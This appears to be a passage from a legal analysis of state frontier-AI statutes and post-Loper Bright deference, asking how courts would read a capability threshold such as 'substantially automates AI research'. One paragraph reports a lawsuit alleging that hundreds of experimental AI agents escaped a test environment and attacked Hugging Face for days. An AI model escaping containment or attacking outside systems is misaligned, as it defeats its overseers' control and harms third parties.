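California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each developer therefore sets the capability threshold and is the first to decide whether its model has reached it.

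No California official makes a capability finding. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but the Act gives it no power to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as trusting companies to manage risk while letting the state check their claims. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. One ground for suing is that a company failed to follow its own framework.

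A suit on that ground could put a capability question before a court with no official finding to defer to. For example, a laboratory's framework might promise tighter security once AI doubles the pace of its research, and the Attorney General might allege that the pace doubled but security stayed the same. The court would have to interpret "doubles" in a company document and then weigh the kind of evidence METR collected at Anthropic. Much would depend on the wording of the promise. If it applies "when the pace doubles", the court has to decide whether the pace doubled. If it applies "when we determine that the pace has doubled", the company will argue that it only had to make an honest determination by the process it described.

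The Act forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

Only the legislature can change who is covered. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the two classes of developer. It must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, which will tend to favor compute thresholds over capability thresholds. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers replaced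 that power with the department's recommendations.

California's largest AI case so far reached court without any agency finding. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of the company's experimental agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but does not mention SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The Act's definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury.

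The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 allows a similar claim when a developer fails to follow its published framework. The state will have to prove the allegation with evidence it obtains itself, and it complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A judge will probably find the facts, because the federal right to a civil jury does not apply in state courts and the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that judges try penalty claims under the unfair competition law. It is less clear whether a penalty suit under SB 53 would need a jury.

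### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The Act uses California's compute and revenue figures and, like California's law, leaves companies to set their own capability thresholds. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

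New York gives an agency a larger role. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law. The legislature wrote the 10^26 figure into the statute, so the office cannot replace it and can only recommend changes in its annual report. The office might try to define looser terms, such as when a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster, but a developer could then dispute whether the office's power to implement the law extends that far.

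After notice and a hearing, the office itself can also impose penalties of $1,000 a day on large developers that fail to file a disclosure statement or to correct a false one. The statement lists matters such as owners, addresses and contacts, so the official findings from a hearing would concern those filings, not what a model can do.

Illinois passed a third law of this kind in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, starting in 2028. This private auditor may be the first outsider to judge whether a company applied its own threshold correctly. A court could treat the audit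 as evidence, but the rules on deference to agencies would not apply to it.

### How state courts review state agencies

State legislatures may eventually ask agencies to make capability findings. Singer and colleagues name fully automated AI research as a challenge that California still has to address. If a state agency made such a finding, *Loper Bright* would not control the review, because the federal APA does not bind state courts when they apply state law.

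California's rule comes from *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had given away musical instruments for promotion, and the state's tax board claimed tax on them, relying on short legal opinions by its own lawyers. A lower court treated those opinions as binding. The California Supreme Court reversed, distinguishing agency rules from agency interpretations. A court reviewing a rule made under lawmaking power from the legislature asks only whether the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. When an agency merely interprets a statute, the court decides the meaning itself and gives the agency's view whatever weight the circumstances justify.

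The power that lawmakers removed from SB 53 would have produced rules of the first kind, with something close to the force of a statute. An agency's guidance on "substantially automates" would be an interpretation, but it could still carry weight. Under *Yamaha*, courts give more weight to an agency's interpretation when the text is technical or open-ended and closely tied to questions of fact and policy, and when senior officials have considered the interpretation carefully and held it consistently. A California appeals court has observed that this approach draws heavily on *Skidmore* (Craig, 2025, *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*).

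California courts sometimes defer less than federal courts to an agency's factual findings. They usually ask whether substantial evidence supports what the agency found after a hearing, but they reweigh the evidence themselves if the decision affects a "fundamental vested right". Economic interests alone seldom qualify. However, in *Goat Hill Tavern v. City of Costa Mesa* (1992), an appeals court approved the stricter review when a city refused to renew a long-established bar's permit. A laboratory that had to withdraw a model already in use would cite that case.

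New York courts apply a different test. Under *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), they do not defer to an agency on a question of pure statutory reading. They do defer when applying a term requires knowledge of industry operations or an evaluation of factual data, unless the agency is irrational or unreasonable. Whether "AI research" includes buying chips looks like a question of pure statutory reading. Deciding whether 20% of research hours is "substantial" looks much more like evaluating data, so New York's rule would help the agency on the mixed question that *Loper Bright* left open. The developer could reply that a new office inside a financial regulator knows little about how AI laboratories work.

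Other states vary widely. Craig found 28 decisions by state and District of Columbia courts that cited *Loper Bright* in the six months after it was decided. Hawai'i's Supreme Court criticized it at length and kept its own rule, which upholds an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute unless it is "palpably erroneous". A Michigan appeals court found *Loper Bright* irrelevant to a dispute under state law, and the top courts of Vermont and North Dakota decided their cases without settling its effect. Courts in states that had already abandoned deference tended to approve of *Loper Bright*. In 2025 Kentucky's legislature directed courts to review agencies' legal interpretations de novo, and Texas's legislature provided that courts need not defer to them.

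*Loper Bright* does matter when a state court has to interpret federal law, as in all three California decisions Craig found. SB 53 could lead to more such cases because it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own. A California judge might then have to decide what the federal standard requires.

### Who decides on each route

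| Route | Meaning of the statute | Facts | Whether 20% is "substantial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency determination | Court, unless Congress delegated the question | Agency, with deferential review | Unsettled |
| Federal civil penalty suit | Judge, with *Skidmore* respect at most | Usually a jury | Usually the jury |
| Criminal prosecution | Judge, with no deference to the government | Jury, beyond reasonable doubt | Jury |
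| State penalty suit | State judge | Judge or jury, depending on the state and the claim | Whoever finds the facts |
| State agency determination | State court, with deference from none to strong | Usually the agency | Varies; New York's rule favors the agency |
| Voluntary commitment | Usually no court | Company or tester | Company or tester, unless another law makes the promise enforceable |

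## Reading the words of the threshold as a court would

In most types of legal challenge, a judge decides what "substantially automates AI research" means. Unless Congress has given that job to the agency, the judge must find the best meaning of each word as of the day the law passed. The Supreme Court repeated in *Loper Bright* that every statute's meaning "is fixed at the time of enactment".

Judges therefore often start with old dictionaries. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a 1934 gun law and looked up "trigger" in dictionaries from 1933 and 1934. If Congress passed the invented statute in 2027 and the agency applied it in 2031, the lawyers would argue over how people used its words in 2027. The law could still cover kinds of research that nobody did in 2027, if they fit what the phrase meant then.

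### "AI research"

Courts usually give words their everyday meaning, even when specialists use them differently. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanists class them as fruit. But when Congress borrows a term from a particular trade, courts may give it the trade's meaning. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the Court read "working conditions" in the Equal Pay Act as industrial job evaluators used the phrase. Their usage covered hazards and physical surroundings but not the time of day, so night work was not a different working condition.

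Both sides in the AI case would therefore bring evidence of how laboratories used "AI research" when Congress acted. The developer would cite the forecasters' distinction between engineering and research taste. The agency could answer that the forecasters were dividing a single activity into parts, one of which was engineering. It could add that laboratories employ "research engineers", a title that OpenAI used in its own capability threshold.

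The rest of the statute also helps the agency. The restriction applies to building a successor model, which requires writing a great deal of code, so a court would probably count that coding as AI research. If it did not, system X would do no AI research, and the agency would lose regardless of its measurements.

However, the agency should not ask for too broad a reading. Every further activity that counts as research, such as buying chips, adds hours that system X has not taken over and so lowers its 20% share.

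### "Automates"

The developer would argue that system X does not automate anything, because people still give it tasks and check its code. The developer would rely on *Cargill*, which concerned a device called a bump stock.

The 1934 law defines a machinegun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock replaces the back part of a semiautomatic rifle with a casing in which the rest of the gun can slide. After each shot, the recoil pushes the rifle back, away from the trigger finger, and the trigger resets. The shooter's other hand then pushes the rifle forward, which bumps the trigger into the finger and fires the next shot. The federal firearms bureau ruled that a rifle with this device was a machinegun, and Michael Cargill, who had surrendered two bump stocks under protest, sued.

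The majority opinion uses six diagrams to explain the trigger mechanism. Pulling the trigger releases a hammer, which strikes the firing pin. The disconnector then catches the hammer and holds it until the shooter lets the trigger move forward. The rifle therefore fires once each time the shooter engages the trigger, and a bump stock only shortens the interval between shots. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the repeated shots did not come from "a single function of the trigger". It added that the rifle did not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter had to keep pushing it forward with the right amount of pressure. The dissenters thought an ordinary speaker would count one pull followed by continuous fire as a single function.

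A developer would compare that forward pressure to the work of its staff, without whom system X would write no useful code. But the gun law specifies the only human act it allows, a single function of the trigger, and the AI statute contains nothing similar. The word "substantially" also suggests that Congress expected people to keep doing some of the work.

Another passage in *Cargill* may help the developer more. The majority accepted that every semiautomatic rifle does some things automatically, such as ejecting the spent cartridge and loading a new one. But those automatic steps did not mean that the rifle fired several shots automatically. In the same way, system X could automate coding without automating research. Congress wrote "automates AI research", so there is good reason to measure the system's share of research hours rather than its share of code.

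The same opinion weighs against using speed as the measure. The dissenters stressed that a rifle with a bump stock can fire about as fast as a machinegun. The majority replied that Congress could have defined machineguns by their rate of fire but had not. Congress could likewise have restricted systems that double the pace of AI research, but it used the word "automates", which describes a transfer of work from people to machines. A faster pace is at most evidence that a transfer has happened. A court would probably measure automation by the share of research hours, which is 20% on the agency's evidence.

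### "Substantially"

The result would then depend on whether 20% is enough. The best-known discussion of the word is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988). Tenants in subsidized housing had sued the federal housing department over unpaid subsidies, and the department settled with most of them for $60 million. The tenants then asked the government to pay their lawyers. A statute allowed this unless the court found that the government's position had been "substantially justified".

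Justice Scalia observed in the majority opinion that "substantial" has two almost contrary meanings. It can mean considerable in amount, as in "a substantial majority". It can also mean true in the main, as when someone's account of an event is "substantially true". In the running example, the choice between them matters a great deal:

| Measure | If "substantially" means "to a considerable degree" | If it means "in the main" |
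|---|---|---|
| 80% of code | Met | Met |
| 20% of research hours | Arguable | Not met |
| At most 1.25 times the old pace | Arguable | Not met |

If the threshold means "in the main," the developer wins on research hours, because system X would have to take over more than half of them. By the same arithmetic, a system that took over that many could more than double the pace of research, which is far above 1.25 times. If the threshold means "to a considerable degree," the court must still decide whether one hour in five is considerable, which is a mixed question of law and fact.

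The *Pierce* majority chose "in the main" largely because of how courts already used similar phrases. "Substantial evidence", for example, means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, not a large amount of it. The majority therefore held that a position is substantially justified if it could satisfy a reasonable person. The tenants had wanted a stricter test, so "in the main" was the easier standard to meet in that case, although it would be the harder one for automation.

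An agency might also borrow the reasonable person from *Pierce* and argue that a system "substantially automates" research whenever a reasonable person could think so. That would build deference into the definition. But the Court in *Pierce* drew the idea of reasonableness from the word "justified", since a position can be justified and still be wrong. Scalia conceded in a footnote that the opposing argument would have had some force if the statute had used "substantially correct". "Automates" is more like "correct" in this respect.

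Ordinary speech does not settle the choice. Most people would picture a "substantially automated" warehouse as one where machines do most of the work, but a company that has "substantially cut" its staff might have cut it by 20%.

The developer could also use *Pierce* to argue for "most" over "considerable." The majority rejected the tenants' proposed test, which fell somewhere between reasonableness and clear proof, partly because there was no accepted place to stop between the two. "Considerable" has the same problem, while "most" has an obvious stopping place at half. The agency could answer that the majority also declined to substitute its own formula for Congress's phrase, and that a judge who requires 50% comes close to making that substitution.

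### The rest of the statute and its purpose

When a word has two plausible meanings, other parts of the statute may show which one Congress intended. They did in a second gun case, *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered kits for building a gun at home. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon, "including a starter gun", that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile. Starter guns normally fire blanks at sporting events, but a person with no special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour to fire bullets.

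Because Congress had named the starter gun, the Court used it as a standard for "readily". The Court considered a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a person who had never seen it before made into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. This took no more time or skill than converting a starter gun, so the kit met the test. Seven of the nine justices agreed that the Act covered at least some kits.

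The invented AI statute has no such example. If Congress had added "including a system that does a quarter of a laboratory's research work", a judge could have compared system X with that. Without an example, the judge would look for contrasts between provisions. Suppose another section required developers to report any system that "assists" AI research. "Substantially automates" would then have to mean more than assisting, but the contrast would not show how much more. The challengers in *VanDerStok* made a similar argument, pointing out that other gun definitions expressly covered combinations of parts and this one did not. Justice Gorsuch answered for the majority that this showed only that the provision was narrower than the others, not where its limits were.

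The severity of the restriction may help the developer, because a judge might doubt that Congress meant to delay the next model at every company whose engineers use a good coding assistant. The agency would reply that Congress wanted safety plans in place before AI took over most of the research, so a threshold of half the research would come too late.

Judges are wary of deciding cases on such arguments about purpose. In *Cargill*, the government warned that excluding bump stocks would make the machinegun ban easy to evade. The majority answered that a law is not useless just because it is narrower than one of its possible purposes. Justice Alito thought the Congress that passed the law would have seen no material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he voted against the government because he found the text clear. "Substantially" is less clear, so purpose would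 probably count for more in the AI case.

A court would give little weight to later statements from Congress about what the words mean. The tenants in *Pierce* cited a 1985 House committee report that supported their stricter test. The majority gave the report no weight, because an earlier Congress had chosen the words in 1980 and the 1985 committee had only kept them.

The choice between the two meanings is close under this hypothetical statute. The severity of the restriction and the most natural meaning of "substantially automated" perhaps favor the developer slightly.

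### A consistent reading by the agency

An agency's own interpretation may decide a close case if it is persuasive and the agency has applied it consistently. In *VanDerStok*, part of the dispute was whether the Act covered unfinished frames, the main structural parts of guns. The firearms bureau had treated some of them as covered for decades, and the majority accepted this as evidence of what the law meant.

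In *Cargill*, by contrast, the majority cited the same bureau's earlier position against it. The bureau had concluded on more than ten occasions that rifles with bump stocks were not machineguns, then reversed itself after a gunman using the devices killed 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017.

A new agency cannot have decades of practice. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court cited a wartime case, *Davies Warehouse v. Bowles* (1944), in which it had declined to follow a price-control official's view of the term "public utility", partly because that view had not yet become a settled practice.

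An agency may make up for some of this by interpreting the statute early. Mulvey and Pepson (2026) conclude in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* that the Supreme Court now respects agencies' interpretations mainly when they date from around enactment and have stayed consistent. Mulvey was lead counsel for fishing companies in *Loper Bright* and is hardly neutral about deference, but the two gun cases fit this account.

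An AI agency would struggle to be consistent because it would have to change its tests every few months as models improved. It could reduce the problem by separating the definition from the tests. For example, it might announce soon after enactment that "substantially automates" means taking over a considerable share of research hours, and keep that definition while it improved how it counted those hours.

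Even so, *Skidmore* may help agencies only a little. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. In 49 of them, the court had to find the best reading of an ambiguous term and did not conclude that Congress had given the agency discretion over it. Agencies won 27 of those 49 cases, or 55%. The courts considered the *Skidmore* factors, such as thoroughness and consistency, in only 15 of the 49, and agencies won eight of those, or 53%. A few courts used the factors against the agency. Fifteen cases are too few to rule out a modest effect, but an agency would be unwise to rely on *Skidmore* if its reading is weak.

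### When courts treat a technical classification as a question of law

The dispute over net neutrality shows how much can depend on who classifies a technology. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose them on a "telecommunications service", which carries a user's data without changing it, but not in the same way on an "information service", which offers a capability for acquiring, storing or processing information.

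In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's view that cable companies offered only an information service. The companies transmitted data, so the question was whether they offered transmission to customers as a separate service or only as an inseparable part of internet access. The majority thought the answer depended on how the technology worked and how companies provided it, and under *Chevron* it left that question to the FCC.

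The FCC then changed its answer as administrations changed. It moved broadband into the telecommunications category in 2015, out of it in 2018 and back in 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington applied *Chevron* and upheld both the 2015 decision and its 2018 reversal.

The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) rejected the 2024 decision. Following *Loper Bright*, the judges interpreted the statutory definitions themselves, held that broadband providers offer an information service, and wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) explains that the court did not consider whether the FCC had acted arbitrarily, because the FCC had already lost on the meaning of the statute. An agency regulating AI could lose the same way, before any judge looked at its measurements.

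The Sixth Circuit's reading has stood. According to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185*, the court declined to rehear the case in March 2025, and the public interest groups that supported the rules decided that August not to seek Supreme Court review. In *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*, Davis Polk expects appeals courts to disagree more often now that each has to interpret statutes independently. Two laboratories in different parts of the country might then have to comply for a time with different meanings of "substantially automates".

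In the bump stock, gun kit and net neutrality cases, the parties largely agreed on how the product worked. They disagreed about which of a few distinct meanings the statute had, and the court's answer applied to a whole class of products. After *Cargill*, an ordinary bump stock did not make any rifle a machinegun.

Several parts of the AI dispute have this character:

- whether "AI research" includes coding
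- whether a system "automates" work that people still check
- whether to count code, hours or speed
- whether "substantially" means "to a considerable degree" or "in the main"

A judge can answer each of these questions without knowing anything about system X, and the answers would apply to every laboratory. After *Loper Bright*, courts will almost certainly answer them independently unless Congress has delegated them to the agency.

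The rest of the finding is different. The two sides dispute whether system X has automated 20% or 12.5% of research hours. A bump stock works the same way on anyone's rifle, but the share of research that system X automates depends on how each laboratory uses it. It might be 20% at one company and 5% at another, and both figures could change within months. If "substantially" means "to a considerable degree", the judge also has to find a point on a continuous scale rather than choose between two categories.

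The justices faced a similar scale in *VanDerStok*, where some gun kits were nearly complete and others lacked essential parts or needed special tools. Gorsuch compared drawing the line to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The challengers had argued that the Act covered no kits at all, so one clear example of a covered kit was enough to defeat them. The Court left the harder kits for later cases and did not explain how judges should review the bureau's decisions about them. A determination about system X would probably resemble a decision about one of those harder kits.

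A developer can make its case more like *Cargill* by accepting the agency's figures for the sake of argument. It could argue that even a system that does 20% of the research does not automate research "in the main". That leaves only a question of law, which the court decides de novo. The developer could still fall back on its own 12.5% estimate if the court preferred the reading "to a considerable degree".

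If the court did prefer that meaning, *Pierce* would give the agency an argument for deference on whether 20% is enough. The Supreme Court decided for itself what "substantially justified" meant, but it held that appeals courts should defer to a trial judge's ruling on whether the government's position met that standard, reversing only for an abuse of discretion. Scalia reasoned that the statute required fees "unless the court finds" that the position was justified, which suggested that Congress meant the trial judge to decide. He added that the trial judge knew the case better and that the question came up in too many different circumstances for a general rule to be useful.

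The invented statute has no phrase like "unless the agency finds". But an agency that has spent months with a laboratory's records will know them better than a reviewing court. Laboratories also use AI in at least as many ways as the government litigates cases.

*Pierce*, however, concerned appeals courts' deference to trial judges, not courts' deference to agencies. Scalia acknowledged that the large sum at stake was a reason for closer review, but he set that aside because the case was unusual. The median award under the statute was less than $3,000. An order that keeps a laboratory from building its next model would nearly always cost the laboratory far more.

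## Deciding whether the statute leaves the line to the agency

A judge looking for the best meaning of "substantially automates AI research" may conclude that Congress wanted the agency to decide how much automation is enough. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge then reviews only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that power and made a reasoned decision.

A delegation could change the result for system X. Suppose the judge reads "substantially" as "to a considerable degree" and would put the line at 25% of research hours. The agency's figure of 20% is below that line, so the developer wins if the statute does not let the agency set its own. If the statute does, the agency could put the line at 15% and win, as long as 15% is a reasonable choice. If the agency chose 10%, even the developer's own estimate of 12.5% would bring system X within the law, and the disagreement between the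 experts would not affect the result.

CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a paper from an environmental law center, points out that *Loper Bright* rests on the APA, not the Constitution. Congress can therefore give an agency more discretion in a later statute than the APA's default allows.

### The three kinds of delegation in Loper Bright

First, Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term. The Court's example was *Batterton v. Francis* (1977), which concerned a welfare program for families with unemployed fathers. Congress had told the federal welfare department to set the standards for "unemployment", and the department let states exclude fathers who were out of work because of a labor dispute. The Court upheld the rule because Congress had left the definition to the department. An AI statute of this kind would cover systems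 that substantially automate AI research "as defined by the agency in regulations". The agency's definition would still have to fit the meaning of those words, so it could not cover a spell-checker.

Second, Congress can let an agency make rules that "fill up the details" of a statute. The phrase comes from *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), in which Chief Justice Marshall distinguished details from important subjects that the legislature must settle itself. If a statute let the AI agency make rules "to carry out this Act", those rules could probably specify how laboratories must log research hours. But a developer would argue that the level of automation at which it must stop building its next model is too important to count as a detail.

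Third, Congress can tell an agency to regulate within the limits of a flexible word, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Court enforced such a limit in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), holding that the Environmental Protection Agency could not treat cost as irrelevant when it decided whether regulating power plants was "appropriate".

The agency would argue that "substantially" belongs in this third group, because Congress chose a word of degree instead of a percentage. The developer would answer that "substantially" describes what a system does, whereas an official applying "appropriate" must decide what ought to happen.

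The agency will need more than an unclear word in the statute because, as Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright*, many or perhaps most statutory ambiguities may be unintentional. The agency's best support comes from two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s.

### Who is a coal producer, and who is an employee

*Gray v. Powell* (1941) arose under the Bituminous Coal Act of 1937, which regulated coal sales but exempted coal that producers consumed themselves. The Act defined a producer only as someone engaged in the business of mining coal. The Seaboard Air Line, a railway company, burned coal in its locomotives and applied for the exemption.

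*The Gray Area* (Stephenson 2026) describes the contracts behind the application. The railway leased coal land and paid the owner a royalty on each ton. The owner leased the mining equipment to a contractor the railway had chosen. The contractor dug the coal, sold all of it to the railway at a fixed price per ton, and carried the risks of running the mine. So the railway had much more control than an ordinary customer, but it did not own or run the mine.

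After a hearing, the coal regulators decided that the railway was not a producer. Neither side disputed the facts. The Supreme Court upheld the decision without defining "producer". In its two easy cases, a company that digs coal from its own land with its own employees is a producer, and a company that buys coal from an unconnected seller is not. Countless arrangements fall between them. Deciding which side of the line one of these falls on, the Court wrote, "calls for the expert, experienced judgment of those familiar with the industry". A court should leave the agency's answer alone if it was a sensible exercise of judgment.

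*NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944) concerned people who sold newspapers on the streets of Los Angeles and wanted to form a union. The National Labor Relations Act allowed this only if they were "employees". The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that administers the Act, found that they were. The publisher called them independent contractors and refused to bargain.

The Court first rejected the publisher's argument that "employee" had its traditional common-law meaning, which excludes independent contractors. It decided that question independently and barely mentioned the Board's view. It then deferred to the Board on whether these particular sellers were employees under the Act. Congress had given the Board the job of working out the limits of the term, so the Court asked only whether the Board's finding had "warrant in the record" and "a reasonable basis in law". Congress disliked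 the outcome and in 1947 amended the Act to exclude independent contractors.

The *Loper Bright* majority accepted that the Court had deferred in both cases but read them narrowly. Roberts stressed that Congress had "specifically" given the coal regulators the power to decide who qualified for the exemption. He also pointed to a later part of the *Gray* opinion, where the Court relied on the text, without deference, to decide whether the phrase "other disposal" of coal covered a transaction that did not transfer ownership. Justice Kagan cited both cases in dissent as evidence that deference had a long history. Roberts replied that Congress had written the opposite rule into the APA only five years after *Gray*.

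### Stephenson's presumption

Stephenson, a law professor at Harvard, argues that *Gray* and *Hearst* supply the test that *Loper Bright* left out. Many statutes empower an agency to take binding action, such as granting a permit or imposing a penalty. If the agency must decide which cases fall under an imprecise term before it can act, a court should presume that Congress left the agency to draw the line. The court then asks only whether the agency drew it reasonably.

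The presumption does not cover questions that a court can answer by analyzing the statute's text and structure, even very hard ones. Stephenson notes that these questions often require choosing among a few distinct alternatives. In *Hearst*, whether the common-law definition applied was such a question, but whether the Los Angeles newspaper sellers were close enough to employees was not.

The approach is older than *Gray*. In *Bates & Guild v. Payne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld the Postmaster General's decision that a series of publications was not a "periodical", although the Post Office had read the word differently for the previous sixteen years. In 1946 the Court deferred to an agency on whether a labor dispute was in "active progress". *Bates & Guild* would particularly help an AI agency, because under *Skidmore* courts give an agency's view less weight when that view changes, but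 an agency with delegated power may move the line if it has good reasons.

Critics have long complained that the Court applied these cases erratically. Their standard example is *Packard Motor Car v. NLRB* (1947), in which the Court decided for itself that factory foremen were "employees", three years after it had deferred to the Board on newspaper sellers. Stephenson answers that the two cases involved different kinds of question. In *Packard*, the company argued that no one who acts in an employer's interest can ever be an employee, a general claim about the Act. When the Court turned to whether foremen made up a suitable bargaining unit, it deferred to the Board.

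Stephenson explains *Skidmore* in a similar way. That case, decided less than a year after *Hearst*, also involved drawing a line, in this instance how much of company firefighters' on-call time counted as work. The Labor Department official who had given an opinion could not issue binding decisions, so Congress had left the line to the courts, which could take the official's opinion as advice.

Stephenson's presumption has two limits that matter for AI. It does not apply when an agency has announced its view informally, without a process such as a hearing or public rulemaking. It also does not apply when the line is so important that Congress must have had its own answer in mind.

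### Two examples: protein and natural quiet

Stephenson illustrates the approach with examples that Justice Kagan used in the *Loper Bright* dissent. Two of them are useful for AI.

One concerns the word "protein". Federal law treats a protein as a biological product, which is approved through a different process from an ordinary drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a protein as a chain of more than 40 amino acids with a specific, defined sequence. The drug company Teva wanted its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone to count as a protein. The FDA refused because the drug is a mixture of chains with varying sequences, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2020 under *Chevron*.

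Stephenson's test would probably leave one part of the FDA's definition to the court and another to the FDA. Whether a protein must have a defined sequence is a yes-or-no question about what the word means. A court could answer it from scientific usage and the rest of the statute, and the answer would decide Teva's case. But the meaning of "protein" doesn't determine whether the line should be at 40 amino acids or 50. If Congress has told the FDA to sort products into proteins and other things, the FDA would have the authority to choose that number.

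The other example concerns sightseeing flights over Grand Canyon National Park, where Congress in 1987 ordered a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet." The government defined this as at least half of the park being free of audible aircraft for at least 75% of the day. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that definition under *Chevron*.

Here too, a court applying Stephenson's test might decide for itself whether "natural quiet" means no audible aircraft or just less noise. It would then defer on the two percentages, because someone had to choose them, and knowledge of the park and its air traffic helps more with that than legal training.

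The Federal Aviation Administration later measured quiet on an average day of the year, which let silent winter days make up for noisy summer ones. The same court sent the matter back in 2002 because the averaging appeared inconsistent with the definition it had upheld. An agency regulating AI could make the same mistake if its rule covered any system that does 20% of the research in any month, but it applied the rule with an annual average.

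### System X under Stephenson's test

The first hurdle for the agency is the wording of the invented statute, which expressly gives it only the power to approve safety plans.

The agency would compare itself to the coal regulators, who could not rule on an exemption without deciding who was a producer. It would argue that it likewise cannot run an approval system without deciding which models need approval. The developer would reply that the coal statute told companies to apply to the regulators for the exemption, whereas the ban here takes effect without any agency decision. On that view, an announcement that system X is covered is only an opinion, like the Labor Department's in *Skidmore*. The developer's argument is fairly strong, but Congress could defeat it by adding that the agency "shall determine" which systems are covered.

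Even if the statute leaves the line to the agency, the court still decides for itself whether "AI research" includes coding, whether a system "automates" work that people check, and which of the two meanings of "substantially" applies. If the court chooses "in the main", the agency loses when the system automates 20% of the work, even under a deferential standard, because no reasonable official could describe a fifth of the work as most of it. Delegation therefore helps the agency only if the court chooses "to a considerable degree".

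In that case the agency may draw the line anywhere within reason. Few judges would accept 2% of research hours as considerable, but most would probably accept a well-explained choice of 15% or 20%.

It is less clear whether the court or the agency should choose between code, hours and speed as measures of automation. They look like a short list of distinct alternatives, which suggests that the court should choose. But *Hardin v. Kentucky Utilities* (1968), which Stephenson cites in support of deference, also involved distinct alternatives. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, could sell electricity only in an "area" it already served. It treated each county as an area, while its opponents wanted to treat each village as one. The Supreme Court accepted the Authority's choice because "area" is vague and the relevant facts were complicated. An AI agency could argue that measuring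 automation also involves a vague concept and complicated facts.

The agency still has a weaker case on the measure than on the percentage, because a court can derive research hours from the word "automates". The justices could derive much less from the word "area".

Finally, the developer could argue that a power to halt every leading laboratory's next model falls under the exception for lines of extraordinary importance. *Loper Bright* repeats an earlier warning that Congress rarely grants extraordinary powers through "vague terms". The agency's best reply is that Congress imposed the halt itself, in plain words, and left the agency only to decide which systems the halt covers. Courts have no settled test for how important a question must be for this exception to apply, so the outcome is hard to predict.

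### Two other accounts of delegation

Courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency settles a major question. Lisa Bressman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes an "ordinary questions doctrine" as a counterpart, under which courts would leave everyday questions about carrying out a statute to the agency. A finding about one laboratory's research hours looks ordinary, but a general rule that stops work at several laboratories at once might not. An agency that wanted to benefit from this approach would therefore have a reason to proceed case by case.

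Kristin Hickman and Amy Wildermuth, also law professors, divide grants of rulemaking power into three types: specific grants, general or "housekeeping" grants, and hybrids of the two. Under their approach, a court reviewing a rule made under a general grant would interpret the statute independently, perhaps with help from *Skidmore*. For rules made under the other two types, it would ask only whether the agency had reasoned properly.

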